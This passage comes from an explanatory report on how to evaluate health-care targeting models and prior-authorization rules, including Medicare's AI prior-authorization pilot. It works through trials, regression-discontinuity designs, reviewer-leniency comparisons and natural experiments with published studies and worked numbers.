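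*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing patients among Medicaid members in Washington State. Two groups of clinics started from the 30 percent of patients at highest risk. One group kept contacting them in order of risk, and the other switched to order of predicted benefit. Staff didn't know which list they had. The switch was associated with 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 members per month.

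That is a large and promising effect, but the clinics weren't randomised. Managers assigned them partly by which were ready, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme and earns money when hospital use falls. The size of the effect is also a little puzzling. Staff reached only 31 percent of the patients, with an estimated reduction of 208 visits among them. If the programme helped only those patients, the average reduction for everyone should be roughly 64, not the estimated 92. The margins of error are wide enough to account for the gap, but something else may have changed at those clinics.

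In India, a charity sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers, but has too few staff to call everyone who stops listening. Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Listenership*, randomised 34,453 women in three successive groups. A model chose which women in the treatment half got a personal call. To compare similar women, the researchers also ran the model on the control half to find those it would have chosen. The calls helped keep women listening.

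The evidence of healthier behaviour is weaker. In the first two groups, 31 percent of the women who had received a call were taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24 percent of the controls. But only two of 22 survey results were significant at the usual 5 percent level, about one more than chance would produce, and neither would be significant after correcting for 22 comparisons. The third group showed no significant difference. The researchers also excluded the 23 percent of chosen women who didn't answer the call, but couldn't identify the equivalent women among the controls. Women who answer their phones may look after their health better anyway, which would make the calls seem more effective than they were.

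An earlier trial in the same programme, described in *Decisions and Deployment* (2026), had a better design for judging a model. Two versions of the model each chose 300 women a week for calls, while a third group got none. Because both versions had the same number of calls, any difference in results would reflect which women they chose. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, the newer version kept women listening significantly better than several alternatives.

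### The ethics of randomising access

When help is scarce, most people will go without it whether or not there is a lottery. This is the usual reply to the concern that it is wrong to deny people help by lottery so that researchers can learn something. *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, a trial with a target of 5,000 patients, puts some of them on a waiting list for a care programme. Each month, UCLA uses a model to pick about 250 of its roughly 480,000 primary care patients for the programme. Nurses can't contact everyone, so a lottery among similar patients needn't reduce the number who get help.

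The argument is weaker when patients' needs differ greatly. If one applicant can't get out of bed and another needs help with shopping, a lottery between them would be hard to defend. The payer can give care to the most urgent cases outside the trial and draw lots among the rest, or randomise between two reasonable rules so that the same number of people get care under each. Scarcity also doesn't justify randomly refusing treatments that an insurer could afford. An insurer that wants to test prior authorization could instead exempt a random group of doctors from it.

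A lottery is also easier to justify when nobody knows whether the programme works. Camden's control group did no worse on the outcomes the trial measured than patients who received an average of 7.6 home visits each, which many people would have thought it unkind to withhold. But if a treatment is already known to save lives, the payer should study how to deliver it, not whether to provide it.

Consent is a separate problem. In Camden, 809 of 1,442 eligible patients gave written consent, so the results may not apply to those who didn't. The US insurer randomised its members without asking them. An ethics board exempted Duru and colleagues' study because they received only anonymous data, but that settles only the researchers' obligations to the patients, not the insurer's. Asking permission may be impractical when a trial assigns whole districts, but the payer can still announce the trial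 and let people opt out of having their records analysed.

Staggered introduction avoids some of these objections because everyone eventually gets the system. The payer still has to be willing to make some clinics wait, and to stop if the first clinics do badly. Sierra Leone's government had good reasons to extend its software after one round of deliveries, but this removed the comparison group before anyone could measure whether more medicine led to fewer deaths.

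## Natural experiments

Most payers never assign an AI system at random. They introduce it everywhere at once or choose the places themselves, so an auditor has to look for people whom the payer treated differently under its own rules for no medical reason. Researchers call this a natural experiment. The difference may come from a score cut-off, a state border, or which reviewer was free when a file arrived.

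### Patients on either side of a cut-off

Suppose a hospital's model scores discharged patients from 0 to 100 for risk, and the hospital offers nurse follow-up to everyone who scores 70 or more. A patient who scores 70.1 is hardly sicker than one who scores 69.9. If the readmission rate drops suddenly at 70, the offer is the likely reason. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

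Few programmes follow their cut-off exactly. Some doctors get lower-scoring patients in, and some patients above the line decline. Say that enrolment rises from 10 percent just below the line to 60 percent just above it, and readmissions fall from 20 to 17 percent. For every 100 patients at the line, the offer brings in 50 more people and prevents 3 readmissions. The cut-off makes no difference to whether the other 50 enrol, so the whole fall must come from the 50 it brings in:

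(17 − 20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = −6 percentage points

Patients with higher scores are sicker, so comparing the average readmission rates on each side of the cut-off would understate the programme's effect. Suppose each point of score adds 0.4 percentage points to the risk of readmission. Without the programme, patients up to five points above the cut-off would return 2 percentage points more often than those up to five points below it. If the programme reduced readmissions by 3 percentage points, the averages would therefore show a fall of only 1. The usual method is to fit a separate straight line to the patients on each side and compare the two lines where they reach the cut-off.

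All this assumes that patients at the line are alike apart from the offer. The assumption fails if a nurse who knows the cut-off keeps retaking a worrying patient's blood pressure until the score reaches 70. It also fails if something else starts at 70, such as a call from a pharmacist. Dividing by 0.5 also assumes that crossing the line affects readmission only through enrolment, and that nobody stays out of the programme because their score is above the line.

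Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, describe several checks. The main one is that age, past illness and anything else that predates the offer should not jump at the line. An unusual number of patients just above the line suggests that someone is adjusting scores. The auditor can also look for false effects at cut-offs where nothing changes, vary the range of scores in the analysis, and leave out the patients closest to the line. Passing these checks doesn't prove that the assumptions hold.

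One example is a study of whether the dye used in scans for lung clots damages the kidneys. It covered 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot. Doctors usually ordered a scan if the result was above a cut-off. Patients above the cut-off were about 60 years old on average and those below it about 50, but most of that gap disappeared among patients close to the cut-off. The study found no evidence of harm. Its margin of error was about 1.2 units of kidney function for the effect of being above the cut-off and about 4.5 for the effect of having the scan. The second margin is larger because being above the cut-off changed the treatment of only some patients.

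A threshold study measures the effect of care on patients whose scores are near the cutoff. It can help a payer decide whether to move the cutoff a little, but it provides little evidence about patients who score 95, and it doesn't compare the model with another way of choosing patients.

### Published threshold studies

The closest published case to the worked example is Kaiser Permanente's follow-up programme, which later tried choosing lower-risk patients in a randomised trial. Marafino, Escobar and colleagues (2021) studied the programme at 21 hospitals in *Evaluation of an intervention targeted with predictive analytics to prevent readmissions*. After it began, the hospitals discharged 411,507 patients and assigned it to the 80,424 whose predicted risk was medium or high. According to Marafino and Schuler, a formal evaluation found that it prevented about 1,210 readmissions a year. They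 estimate from their own model that it prevented one readmission for every 33 patients treated, and that choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of risk could prevent up to 4,458 a year. If the model is right, the benefit to patients at the risk cutoff is a poor guide to the benefit for those at the highest risk.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a machine-learning model that allocates staff attention within a hospital. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and doctor, who meet and work through a checklist. Of 9,938 patients at Stanford Hospital, fewer than a thousand had a highest score within seven points of that threshold. Among them, the alert reduced the share who had an emergency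 team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.8 to 20.1).

The study passed the main checks. Patients' age and past illness didn't jump at the cutoff score of 65, and neither did outcomes before the alerts began. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included patients more than nine points from the cutoff. The estimated effect on deaths was −0.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 5.6. Staff also decide whether to make an emergency call, so a bedside meeting might replace some calls without making anyone healthier.

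Gallo and colleagues sorted patients by their highest score during the stay, counting only scores before any emergency. Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, shows how this can bias the results. Suppose an alert at a score of 66 leads to treatment that stops the score from reaching 80. The patient's highest score stays at 66, so the study compares someone who would have reached 80 with people who never got above 64. The alerted group is sicker, which makes the alert look less effective than it is. In one of Hait's examples, which assumes that alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', a true fall of 4 points in risk appears as a rise of 1 point. The usual test for unusual numbers of patients near the alert threshold would not detect the problem in that example, and narrowing the range of scores doesn't remove it.

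Hait did not assess the Stanford study. Gallo and colleagues saw little delay between patients' first alert and their highest score. Auditors of a funding score can often avoid the problem by using the score from the first decision, even if the payer later recalculated it.

No published threshold study appears to examine a score that sets a patient's care budget. Australia's home care classes would suit one, since the budget jumps at each boundary and assessors can rarely change the result. The secrecy that the Ombudsman criticised would also help, because assessors can't easily aim for a boundary if they don't know where it is. But the department would have to release the underlying scores as well as the classes. Many people might also share the same score, which would leave the auditor with few distinct values near each boundary.

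A threshold can also show the effect of a payment rule. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) uses Medicaid age limits that require prior authorization for a drug only for children on one side of a birthday. A child's age, unlike a score, is almost impossible to adjust.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

When an insurer sends each request to the next free reviewer, patients effectively get a strict or a lenient one by chance. Suppose strict physicians at the physiotherapy insurer refuse 20 percent of requests and lenient ones refuse 10 percent, and that 15.5 percent of the strict group's patients return to hospital within 90 days, compared with 15 percent of the lenient group's. For patients whom a strict physician would refuse and a lenient one would approve, refusal then raises the risk of returning to hospital by 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5 percentage points.

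This works only if the insurer doesn't send harder cases to particular reviewers, strict reviewers would refuse everyone whom lenient ones refuse, and reviewers affect patients only through their decisions. If strict reviewers are also slower, some of the harm may come from waiting. The 5 points apply to borderline cases and might not apply to patients whom every reviewer would refuse. The decision log must also identify the reviewer.

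### Random plans and prior authorization for drugs

Medicare has accidentally created a similar experiment on a much larger scale. Private plans run its drug coverage, known as Part D, and each plan decides which drugs need prior authorization. When a low-income member's plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, Medicare picks a new plan at random unless the member chooses one. In New York in 2009, six of the nine plans Medicare could assign covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required prior authorization for it.

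Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024), in *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, used these assignments from 2007 to 2015. For each drug, region and year, they compared use between people whose assigned plan restricted the drug and people whose plan didn't. Ninety-one percent of members stayed in the plan Medicare chose, and the researchers adjusted for those who switched much as in the threshold example. Before the reassignment, the two groups had used the drugs at almost the same rate. Members paid almost nothing for covered drugs, so differences in price can't explain the results.

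Prior authorization reduced the share of people using a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the people it deterred took a related drug, and the other half took none. Prior authorization saved about $96 per member a year and cost about $10 in paperwork.

These results also show that an auditor who reviews every refusal in a decision log can still miss many of the patients who go without a drug. Of every 100 people who would use a drug if it were unrestricted, 73 get it under prior authorization. To estimate the cost of paperwork, the researchers assumed from earlier studies that plans refuse about 4 percent of requests, which implies about 76 requests and 3 refusals. The other 24 people went without the drug without being refused, presumably because their doctors never requested it. Even if plans refused 15 percent of requests, about half of those who went without would never have had a request.

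Whether prior authorization saved more than the lost drugs were worth to patients depends on which patients it deterred. If it deterred those who valued the drugs least, the lost drugs were worth about $56 per member a year, less than the net saving of $86. If it deterred patients at random, the lost drugs were worth about $207. The researchers estimated these values from how other patients responded to prices, and patients may misjudge what a drug does for them.

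The health results were inconclusive. Restricting all of a person's existing drugs, rather than none, was estimated to lower the risk of death that year by 3.1 percent, but the data were compatible with anything from a 20.1 percent fall to a 13.8 percent rise. Random assignment made the comparison fair, but the estimate was imprecise because deaths were rare and most people had few restricted drugs.

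### Cost-sharing and deaths

Chandra, Flack and Obermeyer (2021), in *The Health Costs of Cost-Sharing*, found clearer evidence of harm from a different rule in the same drug programme. In the years they studied, members typically paid a quarter of their drug costs until total spending for the calendar year reached about $2,500, then paid the full cost until spending was very high. The limit was the same for people who joined partway through the year. Someone who turned 65 and joined in February 2008 had $2,510 to last 11 months, or $228 a month, while someone who joined in September had $628 a month.

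People's drug budgets depended on their birth month, which is close to random. The researchers followed 358,706 people who joined between 2007 and 2012. They focused on those whose spending in their first 90 days put them on track to approach the limit if they had joined early in the year. By December, the early joiners in this group were more likely than later joiners to have passed the limit, and they were taking fewer drugs.

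Each $100 reduction in the monthly budget raised the risk of dying in December by 0.0164 percentage points (13.9 percent), or about one extra death per 6,100 people. The estimate is the same in the 2024 journal version. Many of the drugs people stopped taking, such as those for high blood pressure, can be dangerous to stop suddenly. People at high risk of heart attack or stroke cut back on heart drugs about four times as much as people at lower risk.

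People who join earlier in the year are also slightly older, but the difference in deaths was ten times what age would explain. Among the 70 percent who spent least, who were unlikely to reach the limit, the month of joining had no effect on deaths. Among the 3 percent who spent most, it had the opposite effect, as expected, because early joiners in this group spent enough to reach a second limit, beyond which drugs were almost free. The effect also disappeared after 2011, when Medicare began to reduce what people paid above the first limit.

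The researchers then repeated the analysis 541 times in groups where the month of joining shouldn't matter, such as 66-year-olds. Fourteen of these analyses produced an effect at least as large as the real estimate, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, and the effect may not apply to people who have had time to learn how the limit works.

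Both studies measure the effects of payment rules, not of AI. Human staff or fixed rules could have applied every restriction they studied. The studies show that a payment rule can keep people from treatment even if whoever applies it makes no mistakes, and in one case the rule probably killed some of them. An auditor of AI review should therefore estimate the effect of the rule separately from the effect of the software that applies it.

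### Comparing the WISeR states with others

Medicare's WISeR pilot lets an evaluator compare places, and CMS chose the six states partly for that purpose. Early in the pilot, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) listed how CMS would judge success as an open question. In June, Democratic lawmakers pressed CMS for more data (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). By early December, no official evaluation plan or result appeared to be public.

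Outside researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett carried out the JAMA study, which found an immediate drop in the use of the pilot's services (Brown University, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Levin-Scherz adds that the use of services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes a general slump in these states an unlikely explanation. The data include patients who aren't in Medicare, so the fall of about 15 percent in steroid injections may understate the effect on Medicare patients. If half the injections went to people outside the pilot and their care didn't change, injections for the rest would have fallen by about 30 percent. The study can't show whether patients needed the care they went without, as the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*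 points out.

A fuller evaluation could use Medicare claims and a difference-in-differences comparison. KFF has published a baseline from 2019 to mid-2025. It ends just before CMS announced the pilot, so doctors could not have scheduled procedures early to avoid the new requirement. The evaluator would check whether the pilot and comparison states had followed similar trends, probably leaving out the worst of the pandemic, when many hospitals postponed operations.

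The evaluator should follow everyone who had, for example, severe back pain or a chronic wound before the pilot, not just people whose doctors made a request. Grouping them by the state where they lived in 2025 would keep patients in the right group if they crossed a state border for treatment. The evaluator also has to track people who move to private Medicare plans. With only six pilot states, an unrelated change in one or two of them could distort the result.

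### Why savings could mislead

Skin substitutes (wound grafts) accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on the pilot's services nationwide in 2024, though only 9 percent of the patients who received any of these services got a skin substitute. Spending on skin substitutes had grown twentyfold since 2019, mostly because the average price per treatment rose from $2,300 to $21,200. Spending on the other services combined grew by less than 7 percent.

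On 1 January 2026, the day the pilot began, Medicare also changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide. It now pays $127.28 per square centimetre for most of them, down from an average of $1,470 in 2024. CMS expects this to cut spending on them by nearly 90 percent.

The table applies a 90 percent cut to KFF's 2024 figures and assumes that the pilot has no effect at all.

| | Spending per person on the pilot's services, 2024 | After the price cut alone | Change |
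|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | $748 | $141 | −$607 |
| Ohio | $202 | $73 | −$129 |
| National average | $371 | $92 | −$279 |

A simple before-and-after comparison would make the pilot falsely appear to save a lot of money in both states. If we subtracted the national change, the pilot would seem to save $328 per person in Oklahoma and add $150 in Ohio, only because Oklahoma used to spend far more on skin substitutes. Comparing percentages only partly corrects this, because prices per treatment differed between states and a flat rate cuts the highest prices most.

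The evaluator should therefore analyse skin substitutes separately and count treatments instead of dollars. Even that count could be misleading, because doctors may use fewer skin substitutes once they earn less from them. The pain procedures are a cleaner test, and about 86 percent of the patients in KFF's figures received them.

### Outcomes for the pilot's patients

*New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes released records that include reports of patient harm. An evaluator can use these reports to decide what to measure. For back pain, that could be pain scores, walking ability, opioid prescriptions, emergency visits, later surgery and the time from first consultation to treatment. For wounds, it could be healing, infections and amputations. The evaluator should also count complications of the procedures themselves, because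 patients who avoid an unnecessary implant also avoid the risk of infection from it.

Effects on health will look small in the claims data because most patients still get their procedure. About 207,500 people in the six states received one of the pilot's services in 2024, and if they resembled patients nationally, roughly 178,000 had a pain procedure. If 15 percent of such patients now go without the procedure, and this raises their risk of an emergency visit by 5 percentage points, the average risk for the whole group rises by only 0.75 points. That would still mean about 1,300 more people a year needing emergency care.

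Claims contain no pain scores, and it is too late to survey patients from before January 2026. But if CMS still plans to add deep brain stimulation and the other service it postponed, an evaluator could now survey patients who are candidates for those services in pilot and comparison states.

The pilot may also create a threshold, because CMS has said that doctors with high approval rates may earn an exemption from prior authorization. If CMS sets a fixed rate, an evaluator could compare the patients of doctors just above and just below it. Doctors could try to reach the rate by submitting only the requests most likely to be approved, so the check for an unusual number of doctors just above it would be particularly important.

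### Separating AI review from ordinary prior authorization

Existing Medicare rules may help isolate the effect of AI review, which comparing pilot states with states that have no prior authorization can't do. Hanson notes that Medicare already required prior authorization for some hospital outpatient procedures, including implanted spinal stimulators. If the pilot companies took over those reviews in the six states, patients there switched from ordinary review to AI review, while patients elsewhere stayed with ordinary review. A difference in refusals, waiting times or pain after January 2026 would then reflect the change of reviewer, not the authorization requirement. An evaluator would first have to confirm who handles these requests in each state.

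That comparison can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of how CMS pays the companies. To separate them, CMS could randomly divide requests within each pilot state into four groups. Software would screen the requests in two groups, and clinicians alone would review those in the other two. Within each pair, one group's reviewers would earn a flat fee and the other's a share of the savings. All four groups would use the same coverage rules and deadlines, and equally qualified clinicians. The difference between the two flat-fee groups would measure the effect of the software when reviewers earn nothing extra by refusing requests.
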